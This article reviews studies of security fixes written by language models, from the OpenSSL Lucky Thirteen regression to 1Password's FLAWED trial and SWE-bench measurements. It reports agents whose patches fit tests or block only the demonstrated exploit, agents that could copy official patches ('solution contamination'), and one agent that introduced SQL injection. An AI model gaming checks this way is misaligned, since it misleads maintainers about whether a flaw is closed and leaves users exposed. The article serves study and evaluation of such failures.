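# Security fixes written by language models that introduce new vulnerabilities: timing leaks and other regressions, and how to catch them

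## What a security fix must achieve, and how it can go wrong

A vulnerability is a defect in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owners wanted to prevent, such as reading another user's data or running code on a server. A fix, or patch, is a change to the source code meant to remove the defect. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a database that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by type, so CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, covers thousands of CVEs.

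Vulnerability reports often include a proof of concept, which is an input or script that triggers the vulnerability. The program's maintainers usually also have a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with expected outputs, which they rerun after every change to catch regressions. A regression occurs when a change breaks something that worked before or makes it insecure.

Language models increasingly write such fixes. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists suggesting patches among the security tasks that people already give to models, along with finding and explaining flaws. A model's fix can reach a project in several ways. An editor may offer it while a developer types. A service may open a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can merge or refuse, as soon as a scanner reports a problem. An agent, a model with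 access to the code and build tools, may edit files, run the tests, read the failures and edit again until everything passes. In feedback that appears in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the AI company Anthropic observed that patch generation has outpaced patch verification.

### Three conditions and the outcomes they allow

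A correct fix removes the flaw on every path, preserves the program's intended behaviour and adds no new flaw.

A path is a route through the code from something an attacker controls to the operation that does the damage, and one defect often has several. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes such a case in Apache InLong, a framework for moving data between systems. The maintainers had repaired an access-control flaw that became public in 2023. A sibling operation, forceDelete, had the same root cause (the defect that makes the vulnerability possible) and stayed vulnerable for more than three years. When models wrote patches for the 2023 flaw, some of those patches also fixed forceDelete, although the models had not been told to look there. Other official patches in the study failed more obviously. The one for CVE-2022-4684 put its repair in the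 wrong place and did not stop the proof of concept.

A fix must also do more than stop the proof of concept. 1Password asked two models to repair six recent vulnerabilities. One was in Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications, where hostile text could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often escaped selected characters in the input. That may stop the known malicious string, but another string could still reach the evaluator. A sound fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. 1Password recorded this kind of fragility separately and still counted a patch as complete if it closed every known route, which is a lenient standard because attackers can look for other routes.

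A security fix must also preserve the program's intended behaviour. A server that refuses every request is safe from most attacks but useless. 1Password found subtler failures. Some patches closed the vulnerability but changed how the program parsed expressions, or made it reject valid input along with malicious input.

A security fix must close the vulnerability, introduce no new one, and preserve ordinary behaviour. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives eight combinations. 1Password's classification reduces them to five because it distinguishes outcomes by ordinary behaviour only when the original vulnerability is closed and no new one has appeared.

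| Old flaw gone? | Intended behaviour kept? | New flaw added? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Correct fix |
| Yes | No | No | Secure, but the program has lost or changed a function |
| No | Either | No | Vulnerability still open |
| Yes | Either | Yes | One vulnerability traded for another |
| No | Either | Yes | Old vulnerability still open and a new one beside it |

A patch with any of these outcomes can compile, pass every test and stop the proof of concept.

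### Plausible fixes and correct fixes

A test suite checks only a sample of what a program does. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019), which deals with programs that run on blockchains, explains that repair tools work from an incomplete specification, such as a test suite, because no complete formal specification of the intended behaviour exists. A patch can therefore pass every test in the suite and still fail one outside it. Researchers call a fix plausible if it passes the available checks, and correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug", as *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) defines it.

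The distinction comes from automated program repair, a field that produced patches well before language models could. One of its best-known tools, GenProg, took a C program and a test suite in which at least one test failed. It made random edits, deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program, and kept a version that passed. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure. Only 110 were plausible. The other 304 failed tests but had been accepted, largely because the acceptance scripts checked a program's exit code and ignored its output. Five patches were correct, and together they fixed two defects.

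Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. In libtiff, a library for image files, a check against integer overflow (a number growing too large for its storage) was firing on legitimate input. The test suite covered this false alarm but had no case in which the check should fire. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back CVE-2006-2025, a flaw that could let a remote attacker run arbitrary code. Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed each bad patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after two more tests were added it produced none.

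People also write fixes that overfit to tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues took 998 buggy programs from a first-year programming course and used two independent test suites, one to build each patch and the other to grade it. Patches from GenProg and a similar repair tool often broke functions that the first suite barely covered. The students' own repairs had the same weakness, and the tools did no worse than the students.

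Like GenProg, an agent that edits until the tests pass relies on those tests to judge its patches, though its guesses are far better. In *The Art of Repair* (2025), researchers inspected by hand 3,298 plausible patches that language models wrote for ordinary bugs. They found that 3,167 were correct and 131 merely fitted the tests.

Security fixes have a worse record. In 1Password's trial, more than half left the vulnerability open, added another or did both. Part of the difference must come from the choice of cases, since 1Password chose vulnerabilities that needed changes in several places. But *Not Just Any Example* (2026) also warns that a generated patch can fit the available tests without resolving the security issue. This is to be expected, since developers mostly write tests for inputs that users send, while a correct security fix must also withstand the unexpected inputs that an attacker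 looks for.

Some flaws, such as timing leaks, do not change a function's output, so tests that check only the output cannot detect them. A timing leak occurs when running time depends on secret data in a way an observer can measure. For example, a comparison that stops at the first wrong byte takes longer when more of the leading bytes in a guess are correct.

### A precedent: OpenSSL and Lucky Thirteen

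Even very capable programmers introduced new vulnerabilities in security fixes before language models began writing them. OpenSSL is a library that many servers use for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. On 5 February 2013, OpenSSL (2013) announced a fix for Lucky Thirteen, CVE-2013-0169, a timing leak that allowed an attacker to recover encrypted text. Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway had discovered the leak. Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper of Google prepared the first version of the fix, and three OpenSSL developers refined it. The fix introduced a second vulnerability, CVE-2016-2107. Its public record, GCVE's *CVE-2016-2107* (2016), attributes it to "an incorrect fix for CVE-2013-0169".

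This code handles records, the units in which TLS sends data. In the older CBC mode, the sender appends a message authentication code (MAC) to the data. The MAC is a keyed checksum that reveals tampering, and here it is 20 bytes long. The sender then pads the result to a multiple of 16 bytes and encrypts it. Every padding byte holds the same number, which is one less than the number of padding bytes. For example, five bytes of data and a 20-byte MAC make 25 bytes, so the sender adds seven padding bytes, each with the value 6, to reach 32.

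The receiver decrypts the record, reads the padding length from the last byte, and uses that length to locate the MAC. It must not reveal whether the padding was valid. If it behaves differently for bad padding than for a bad MAC, it is a padding oracle, and an attacker can recover a message byte by byte by sending many altered records and observing its behavior.

To stop the timing leak, the developers rewrote this check as constant-time code, meaning code whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secret data. According to OpenSSL (2016), the new version always read and compared the same bytes, but it no longer checked that the record had enough data to hold both a MAC and the padding. Cloudflare's *Yet Another Padding Oracle in OpenSSL CBC Ciphersuites* (2016) works through the consequences for a record of 32 bytes:

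1. The MAC takes 20 bytes and the padding length takes one, so an honest record has room for at most 32 − 20 − 1 = 11 further bytes of padding.
2. The checking loop always covers the same 20 + 11 = 31 bytes. For each byte it computes masks, values that switch a comparison on or off without a branch, so that the byte counts as part of the MAC, as padding or as neither.
3. The position of the MAC depends on the padding length that the record claims. A claim of 12 pushes one byte of the MAC out past the front of the record, where the loop never looks. A claim of 31 or more pushes out all 20.
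4. No comparison with the MAC then remains, and the record passes if all its bytes hold the claimed value, as padding should.
5. Later code subtracts the padding from the record's length and gets a negative number. The variable cannot hold negative numbers, so the length wraps round to more than four billion, and the server rejects the record as too long.

The server therefore answered most altered records with a bad-MAC error and these few with a different error, which revealed what the decrypted bytes were. Juraj Somorovsky, who found the flaw, explained in *curious padding oracle in openssl cve* (2016) that an attacker needed no timing measurements, because the server sent its error unencrypted if the altered record replaced the client's final handshake message. The attacker still had to be able to make the victim's browser connect repeatedly and to control some of the text it sent. Somorovsky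 thought the attack very hard to carry out, though easier than Lucky Thirteen. A successful attacker could recover at least 16 bytes of a secret such as a login cookie. The fix added one line, which marks the check as failed if the claimed padding exceeds the possible maximum.

Other mistakes in the 2013 repair were found within weeks. On 11 February, Henson noted in the change log for the next release (*update CHANGES*) that the original fix had not worked with small records or on processors with AES-NI, a set of instructions that speeds up encryption. On 28 February, Ubuntu's *USN-1732-2* (2013) temporarily withdrew the fix because it caused decryption failures on the same processors. On 18 March, Fedora Project's *fix random bad record mac errors (#918981)* (2013) corrected rare false alarms about bad MACs. Users report failures like these because they disrupt legitimate connections, whereas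 the missing length check did not affect such connections and remained until Somorovsky reported it on 13 April 2016.

Several things hid the flaw. It was only in the separate code for AES-NI processors, while the general version, which Langley had repaired, was sound. The commit log preserved by Software Heritage (2013) dates the timing fix for the AES-NI file to 2 February, three days before the announcement, which can't have left much time for review. As Cloudflare pointed out, constant-time code has to tolerate out-of-range values without any outward sign, so a mistake that might have crashed an ordinary program did not crash this one. Random testing would not have helped, because by Cloudflare's calculation only 225 of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible contents of a 32-byte record get through without a MAC comparison.

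Somorovsky concluded that such patches need negative tests, which send deliberately invalid padding and check that the server rejects it properly. Such a test, run with a tool called TLS-Attacker, revealed the flaw. Somorovsky (2016), in *Systematic Fuzzing and Testing of TLS Libraries*, also used the tool to find padding oracles and memory errors in other libraries, including Botan and MatrixSSL. In MatrixSSL, a bad patch for Lucky Thirteen had led to a buffer overread, in which the program reads past the end of a block of memory.

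## How often model-written fixes fail or add a flaw

The Lucky Thirteen repair is a single case, so it doesn't show how often security fixes go wrong. Three studies have measured this for fixes written by language models. Their figures range from more than half of patches to fewer than one in a hundred, largely because they count different things. News reports tend to combine unfixed vulnerabilities, changed behaviour and new vulnerabilities into one share of "broken" patches, which makes new vulnerabilities look much more common than the researchers found.

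### 1Password's trial on six recent vulnerabilities

The most widely reported figures come from Off-by-1 Labs, the research unit of the password manager company 1Password. It published them on 6 August 2026 under the name FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects") and revised the text on 26 October.

The researchers wanted vulnerabilities that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, because a model that has read the official patch may simply remember it. Keith Hoodlet, the head of the unit, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that trials on older vulnerabilities overstate success for this reason. The researchers therefore chose six vulnerabilities that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet list the other criteria in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The software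 had to be open source, the flaw had to be severe and already fixed, and the official patch had to make substantial changes across several files, functions or code paths.

One of the six was "Copy Fail", which lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain full control of it. Another let attackers escape the sandbox that Chrome uses to contain hostile web pages. The remaining four let attackers run code through Spring AI, the message broker ActiveMQ, the mail server Exim and Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI. The six average 9.1 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

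OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches. Both had the access their makers grant for security work and otherwise ran with default settings. Each model worked in three ways: it wrote a patch in one go, revised it with feedback from a validator, or explored the code freely. For each vulnerability, the researchers prepared nine prompts that differed in tone, detail and accuracy, and some deliberately contained errors. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of prompt and way of working, which gave 540 patches per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 in all. An attempt cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. This covers writing the patch and running the automatic validation, but not establishing that the patch is correct.

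Because the software was open source, an agent could look for the official patch and copy it, which is impossible when a vulnerability has no patch yet. NIST, the American standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would lack in the realistic setting. 1Password had the transcript of every attempt checked for signs of this and excluded 400 attempts, leaving 6,080 patches in the reported results.

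Of these fixes, 26.0% closed the vulnerability, kept the program's behaviour and added no new one. Another 20.1% closed the vulnerability but changed something unrelated. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

That last group contains three kinds of patch. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 49.3% of all patches left at least one route to the old vulnerability open without adding a new one, 2.3% closed the old vulnerability but added a new one, and 2.2% left the old one open and added a new one. In total, 51.5% of patches left the old vulnerability open and 4.5% added a new one, a ratio of about eleven to one. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, gives the same two percentages.

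CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* put the success rate at 47% and described it as the share of patches that fixed the flaw without introducing new problems. The real figure for such clean fixes is 26.0%. The reported 47% is close to the total when the 20.1% of patches that closed the vulnerability but broke something else are also counted.

Even the 26.0% overstates the success rate, since it includes fragile patches, which leave the dangerous operation in place. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 37.5% of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. It quotes Hoodlet as saying that only about 17% of the clean patches fixed the root cause, but 1Password's own page, *Closing the gap between assumption and reality*, gives the 17% as a share of all patches. The page must be right, because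 removing a third of the 26% leaves about 17% of all patches, whereas 17% of the clean patches would be only 4% of the total.

The average also combines results from good and misleading prompts. Clean fixes fell to 15% with wrong guidance and reached only 31% with vetted guidance. Success also varied considerably between vulnerabilities. Although the models made thousands of attempts, the sample for predicting how a model will do on other flaws is only six vulnerabilities.

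### Who graded the patches

There were too many patches (6,080) to grade by hand, so the models graded them. The model that wrote each patch graded it in a fresh session with a different prompt, and the other model graded it too. The models differed in how they judged their own work, so Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades and sent disagreements to human reviewers. The graders used the official patch as the standard of a complete and correct repair.

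The blog post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) made the sharpest criticism of this method. Its evidence falls well short of supporting its accusations of bad faith, but it cites details from the paper that the press had overlooked. The automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Averaging two models' grades doesn't correct mistakes that both models make.

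The kernel's maintainers first fixed Copy Fail by reverting an earlier change, but this brought back an off-by-one error (a limit that is wrong by one), which they corrected in the next commit. The graders used the faulty first version as their answer key, which affected the count of new flaws. The same error appeared in 129 of 400 Copy Fail patches from ChatGPT and 119 of 383 from Claude, and the graders caught 24 of these 248. The researchers found the rest by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected official code, which doesn't require a model's judgement.

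The recorded 4.5% is about 270 patches. Adding the 224 that the graders missed would raise the rate of new flaws to roughly 8%, if none of them had already been counted for another new flaw. That is nearly double the published rate, though still far below the rate of unfixed vulnerabilities, and the increase comes from checking for one known error in one program.

In the Chrome case, the graders were too lenient about the old flaw. The vulnerability was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Around 40% of the patches with the right overall design had only moved the mistake into a callback, a function that runs later. As flyingpenguin points out, many of these passed as clean fixes. Both known errors inflate the share of clean fixes in this trial, so the true figure was probably below 26%.

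Other critics thought the trial was unfair to the models because 1Password had kept the default settings, limited the cost and supplied wrong information in some prompts. A team that uses a patching agent seriously would do none of these by choice. This objection concerns what the number represents rather than whether it is correct, so it and the objection about grading errors can both be valid.

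Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticised FLAWED's scholarship. FLAWED contained arithmetic errors, claimed that there was very little prior work although Meta's AutoPatchBench, for example, was easy to find, and used the term "peer review" for comments from three colleagues in the industry. Hussain used to work at the security company Trail of Bits, which published its own rebuttal in September. The company had a stake in the matter because FLAWED criticised two patches from an OpenAI programme in which Trail of Bits was a partner. None of Hussain's points changes FLAWED's counts, but they are a reason to prefer its released data to its prose.

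In the October revision, 1Password kept all three headline rates but conceded that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce. It also released every patch, including the 400 excluded ones. The paper's title originally referred to frontier models' patches in general. It now refers to patches for "complex, novel vulnerabilities", which more fairly describes what the researchers tested.

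### Ordinary bug fixes, and the "nine times" figure

A fix for an ordinary bug can also add a vulnerability. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) used SWE-bench to count how often this happens. SWE-bench is a collection of about 21,000 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the change that resolved it. Few of the issues concern security, so there is usually no old vulnerability to fix, and the study measures only new ones.

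Sajadi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the text of each issue and the files that the developers had changed, and had it rewrite those files. They then used three static analysers, which search source code for dangerous patterns without running it, to compare the code before and after each patch, and kept only the new warnings. If at least two analysers raised new warnings in the same file, the first author inspected each warning by hand.

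These filters removed almost all the warnings. Llama's patches drew 1,440 new warnings from the analysers, of which 135 were real vulnerabilities. The developers' patches for the same issues drew 1,398, of which only 12 were real. The raw counts alone would have made the model and the developers look about equally safe.

The ratio of 135 to 12 is about eleven to one. An earlier version of the study put it at nearly nine to one. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) repeats that earlier figure as a finding about agents, although it came from a model that worked without tools.

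In the latest version of the paper, Sajadi and colleagues also gave a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set. They chose this small model partly because it was cheap to run. It added three vulnerabilities, compared with two for the developers and nine for Llama. Five vulnerabilities can't be split more evenly than three to two, so the result gives no sign that the newer model is worse than the developers, but five are far too few to prove that the two are equal. The "nine times" figure therefore describes Llama 3.3 and is a poor guide to language models in general.

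The absolute rates are low. Llama added a vulnerability in 131 issues, or 0.6% of the total, and GPT-5.4 nano in 0.1% of the test set. These are minimum figures, because a flaw counted only if one analyser flagged it and a second also raised a new warning somewhere in the same file. One of Llama's patches shows the kind of flaw that can be missed. In response to an issue asking for better password hashing, Llama added a password check that computed an MD5 hash and compared it with the stored hash using Python's ordinary `==` operator. Sajadi and colleagues list the patch for its use of MD5, which makes stolen hashes easy to crack, but the comparison is also a weakness because it can leak timing information.

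The study's design disadvantages the models in two ways. The inspector assumed that an attacker could reach any function unless the code contained a visible check. More importantly, the developers' patches were versions that projects had accepted, usually after review, while the models' patches were raw output. A competent reviewer would have caught some of those 135 vulnerabilities.

The study also covers four agent systems on the test set. AutoCodeRover added three vulnerabilities, HoneyComb two and SWE-agent four, all close to the two that developers added. OpenHands added 44, but 35 of them came from three issues in which it had rewritten large parts of the project. One of its patches was more than half a million lines long.

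In one example, OpenHands tried to fix a validation step in Django, a web framework. The step failed because a sort order had ended up in the wrong part of a database query. The developers removed the sort order before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer and built the query as text, inserting column names directly into it. This made SQL injection possible, which the database layer normally protects against.

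Llama's vulnerable patches also changed more files on average than its patches overall (1.72 compared with 1.25), although they contained fewer lines. The number of files changed therefore seems to be a better warning sign than the number of lines. The difference in files is modest, and Sajadi and colleagues found no reliable link between vulnerabilities and the size of the project or the complexity of the new code.

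### Fixes that pass the tests and stay exploitable

Reviewers usually see a patch after it has passed the tests, so they need to know how many of the patches that pass still leave the vulnerability open. Al-Maamari reports the numbers needed to calculate this.

The trial used 64 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of known flaws in Java programs, each with an official patch, a test suite and a proof-of-concept test. A model from Google's Gemini Flash series wrote five patches for each vulnerability. The paper gives the model's version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in another. The prompt named the type of weakness and asked for the corrected code. The model had no tools and could not retry a patch. One run failed for technical reasons, which left 319 patches.

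| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability closed, all tests pass | 79 | 24.8% |
| Vulnerability open, all tests pass | 33 | 10.3% |
| Vulnerability closed, some test fails | 1 | 0.3% |
| Vulnerability open, some test fails | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

The 10.3% understates the risk for a reviewer who sees only patches that pass, because the build or the tests would stop most of the failed patches before review. In this trial, only 112 patches passed every test, and 33 of those, or 29%, were still exploitable.

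A single failed test was enough to put a patch in the group that failed on both counts, so that result is less serious than it sounds. The typical patch in the trial passed 99.9% of the tests that the official patch passed. The model mostly left the program working but did not remove the flaw.

For permission flaws, which let users do things they have no right to do, 35% of the patches passed every test but remained exploitable. Al-Maamari takes this as a reason to direct human review to access control. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin, because the 35% is seven of 20 patches, and those 20 cover only four flaws, with five patches each. There is somewhat more evidence that success varies by type of flaw. The model succeeded with 45% of its 40 patches for infinite loops and none of its 40 for input validation. A loop that never ends is wrong in any program, whereas validating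 input requires knowing what the particular program should accept.

The study provides little evidence about new vulnerabilities. Al-Maamari ran one static analyser over the patches, but only to check whether it still raised warnings, and did not count new flaws separately.

### How often people's fixes fail

Models' failure rate is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison, and flyingpenguin rightly objects that 1Password's trial doesn't include one. Older research gives some idea of how often human fixes fail. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Frank Li and Vern Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. About 7% failed to close the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Zuoning Yin and colleagues, 2011) looked at bugs of all kinds, sampling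 fixes made after release in four large operating systems, and found that between 14.8% and 24.4% were incorrect.

These rates for human fixes are well below 1Password's 51.5% for vulnerabilities left open by models' patches, but the fixes were produced and checked under different conditions. The human fixes had already been through whatever review their projects required, while the models' patches were first drafts. Graders could compare the models' patches with an official patch. For the human fixes, researchers could count only failures that somebody later noticed, so the rates are minimums. The flaw in Apache InLong's forceDelete operation, for example, went unnoticed for more than three years.

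On hard vulnerabilities, people may do much worse than 7%. flyingpenguin found two cases in 1Password's paper where one can check the maintainers' own first fix. The kernel's first fix for Copy Fail contained the off-by-one error. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server, rejected a patch from Trail of Bits and wrote their own, which let a client crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but in the kernel case, about a third of the models' patches repeated a mistake that expert maintainers had just made.

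Sajadi and colleagues made the fairest comparison available, applying the same filters to developers' and models' fixes for the same issues. However, their comparison covers ordinary bugs, and the developers had the advantage of review. A comparable study of security fixes would need to have people and models repair the same new vulnerabilities under the same conditions, which none of these studies did.

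### Why the rates differ

Set side by side, the three trials barely overlap in what they measured.

| Study | Task | Old flaw left open | Behaviour changed | New flaw added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Six recent, severe vulnerabilities | 51.5% | 20.1%, counted only where the old flaw was gone and no new one had appeared | 4.5% recorded; about 8% with the known misses |
| Al-Maamari | 64 known Java vulnerabilities | 61.8%; another 13.2% did not compile | 51.7% failed at least one test | Not measured |
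| Sajadi and colleagues | About 21,000 ordinary issues | Does not apply | Not measured | 0.6% of issues for Llama 3.3; 0.1% for GPT-5.4 nano on the test set |

The share of clean fixes is almost the same in the two security trials, 26.0% in 1Password's and 24.8% in Al-Maamari's, but this looks like a coincidence. 1Password gave strong agents very hard problems, while Al-Maamari gave a lighter model easier and older problems, but only one prompt and no chance to run anything. Difficulty clearly matters, since vulnerabilities with larger official patches tended to get worse repairs in Al-Maamari's data, and 1Password had picked its cases for their large patches. On a routine flaw with a one-line remedy, either of 1Password's models would presumably do much better than 26%.

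The gap in new flaws, between 0.6% and 4.5% or more, has different causes. A security fix alters code that an attacker can reach and has reason to study, so a mistake there is more likely to create a vulnerability than a mistake in most ordinary bug fixes. The detection methods also differ, and a model that reads a whole patch can report kinds of flaw that a static analyser has no rule for.

How strictly patches are checked matters just as much. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference. A trial that accepts any patch that stops the proof of concept will show a higher success rate than one that also looks for other ways to trigger the bug, even if the patches are identical.

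The security company Veracode tested 100 models and found that they introduced a common type of vulnerability in 44% of the tests. CyberScoop reported these results as similar to 1Password's, but Veracode's figure covers model-written code in general, so it does not measure how often a patch for a known vulnerability adds another.

Finally, all three sets of rates were measured on particular models, and models change quickly. CyberScoop noted that 1Password had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which the two companies were already supplying to key industries for security work. Neither of the other studies included them. Llama 3.3 added nine new flaws and GPT-5.4 nano added three on the same issues, but the counts are so small that this is only weak evidence that newer models add fewer flaws. The studies do not show whether newer models are better at closing every route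 to an old vulnerability. In 1Password's trial, fixes left a route open far more often than they added a new flaw.

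## Briefing the model and asking for another attempt

Whoever asks a model for a fix decides what to tell it about the vulnerability, which tools to give it, and whether to ask again if the result looks poor. Each choice affects the patch, and some that seem helpful make it worse.

### Guidance about the cause

According to 1Password's page as revised in October, the share of clean fixes in its trial ranged from 15% when the briefing contained a wrong root cause or fix direction to 31% when it contained carefully vetted information. In August, the press reported a much larger effect. Underhill, for example, gave success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance.

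The 65% and the 31% probably measure different things. Only 26% of all patches were clean, so if the August figures covered only clean fixes, more than two thirds of the prompts must have contained wrong guidance. More likely, the August figures also include patches that closed the vulnerability but changed something else. That explanation doesn't fit the rate for wrong guidance, which is about 15% in both sets and would mean that nearly all the successful patches in that group were also clean. The revised 31% is the safer figure for clean fixes.

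The August figures are still useful because they include prompts without guidance. Compared with those prompts, correct guidance raised scores by about 15 points and wrong guidance lowered them by about 35, so a guess about the cause must be right roughly 70% of the time to be worth including. The exact threshold is uncertain because the automatic grading was unreliable. But even flyingpenguin, the trial's harshest critic, accepts that the fifty-point difference between correct and wrong guidance remains credible despite such poor grading. Grading errors that fall evenly on all prompts would obscure a difference between them rather than create one.

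Underhill also reports that the models often kept following flawed instructions even when the results of their own runs contradicted them. 1Password therefore advises developers to leave out guidance they are unsure of.

Accurate detail in the prompt helps. In the August figures, the richest prompts raised the success rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, but they did little to reduce the number of new vulnerabilities. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Sajadi and colleagues, suggests which details matter. Most of the vulnerabilities that Llama 3.3 added came from bug reports without code examples, a description of the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. This is only a correlation, and vague reports may describe harder bugs, but these details are easy to supply.

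### Letting the model run its patch

The three workflows in 1Password's trial differed in the feedback a model received and in what determined when a patch was finished. According to Mierczuk and colleagues, the description of a vulnerability could include a script that reproduces it, which an agent could run to check its work.

A model that gets one attempt cannot correct a compilation error or a misunderstanding. Feedback from a validator can help it fix such mistakes, but also steers it towards whatever the validator checks. If the validator checks only a single proof of concept, the model can pass by blocking that one input. Underhill describes this "tunnel vision" as a recurring failure in the trial, where models concentrated on the demonstrated exploit and overlooked similar vulnerable paths elsewhere. A model that explores freely can look for those paths, but it has to judge when to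 stop, and it has the most opportunity to look for the official patch.

1Password's headline rates are averages across the three ways of working, so they don't show which is best. A Northwestern University study of 112 security bugs gives better evidence that feedback helps. According to Pogorelec, telling an agent how to build and test the code raised its success on C and C++ bugs by 20 points, with no change to the model. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and to keep domain experts as the final reviewers. A brief should therefore include the exact build and test commands and more than one input that triggers the vulnerability.

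### Naming the weakness

Guidance can also be much shorter, simply naming the weakness to avoid. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for Python projects. Developers had originally written each feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it, so the projects' tests, some of which the researchers revised, can check both that new code works and that it avoids the old flaw. In one task, the agent wrote a password check whose timing revealed which usernames existed.

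The agent was SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. It worked under three kinds of security instruction:

| Instruction | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Choose the likely weakness types first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Avoid this exact weakness type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

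Naming the exact type produced six more secure solutions and three fewer working ones. Differences of this size could be partly chance.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that warning a model has two competing effects. The model defends against more risks, so some insecure solutions become secure. But it may also focus on security and neglect a required function or an edge case, so some secure solutions that had worked stop working. The loss was greater when the agent chose the weakness types itself. It picked 7.2 per task on average, although only 1.1 applied, and it often missed the right one. Code that defends against half a dozen irrelevant weaknesses has many chances to reject valid input.

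These were requests for new code, and the evidence on repairs is mixed. *Not Just Any Example* cites CWEFT, which found that naming the CWE type helped with Java repairs, and VulnRepairEval, which found only limited gains from better prompts when it tested patches with working exploits. Someone repairing a known flaw usually knows its type already, so naming it takes no extra work. Reminding the model to preserve behaviour may not be enough to prevent the functional loss, because the requests in SusVibes already described what the feature should do. Running the functional tests after each change is more reliable.

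### Security requirements and earlier fixes

The public description of a vulnerability is often a poor brief because it leaves the model to work out what is wrong. *Not Just Any Example* used a model to sort 3,888 CVE descriptions into 12 classes by the security requirement that the code had violated, such as the rule that a write must stay inside its buffer. A quarter fitted none of the classes, mostly because they did not say which rule the code had broken. Descriptions that mentioned denial of service fell into all 12 classes, and those whose only label was CWE-20, improper input validation, fell into 11.

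Knowing the requirement may not be enough to choose the right repair either. The researchers compare three programs that looked up entries outside a table. In the Linux kernel's sock_diag code, developers rejected an unsupported number. In tpm2-tss, a library for security chips, developers enlarged the table by one entry because the program was meant to support the value being looked up. In a Linux watchdog driver, developers corrected the search, which had failed on a valid timeout of 30 seconds. A patch that only rejected the value would have kept all three programs within bounds but broken two of them. The brief therefore has to specify which inputs are valid.

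The repair experiment in *Not Just Any Example* used security requirements to choose examples of earlier fixes, but did not state those requirements to the models. Four models received vulnerable C and C++ functions from 291 cases, without a description of the flaw or a hint about its location. Each model wrote a plan and then the code. It had three tries at each repair, and the repair counted as a success if any try passed.

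| Examples in the prompt | Average success within three tries |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Three random fixes | 36.9% |
| Three fixes with similar code changes | 49.2% |
| Three fixes chosen by the violated requirement | 48.5% |
| Three carefully screened fixes | 56.9% |

The examples helped mainly with diagnosis. Plans identified the unsafe operation and the missing protection 33% of the time without examples and 47% with examples of similar fixes. In one case, a Linux network driver sent users a partly uninitialised structure, which could expose old memory contents. The model GLM-4.5-Air added a pointer check but didn't clear the structure when it was given random examples. When the examples cleared whole structures before sending them, it cleared this one too, as the developers had.

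These gains are probably larger than a practitioner would see. In the main experiment, the researchers searched for relevant examples using the developers' own fix, which nobody has while a vulnerability is still open. When they searched with a model's preliminary fix instead, only part of the gain remained, even though the model had been given hints about where to make changes. On the hardest cases, even examples found with the developers' fix added less than six points. A model, GPT-6 Luna, also judged success by comparing source code. The researchers reviewed 60 patches it had accepted and found that five did not block the dangerous path.

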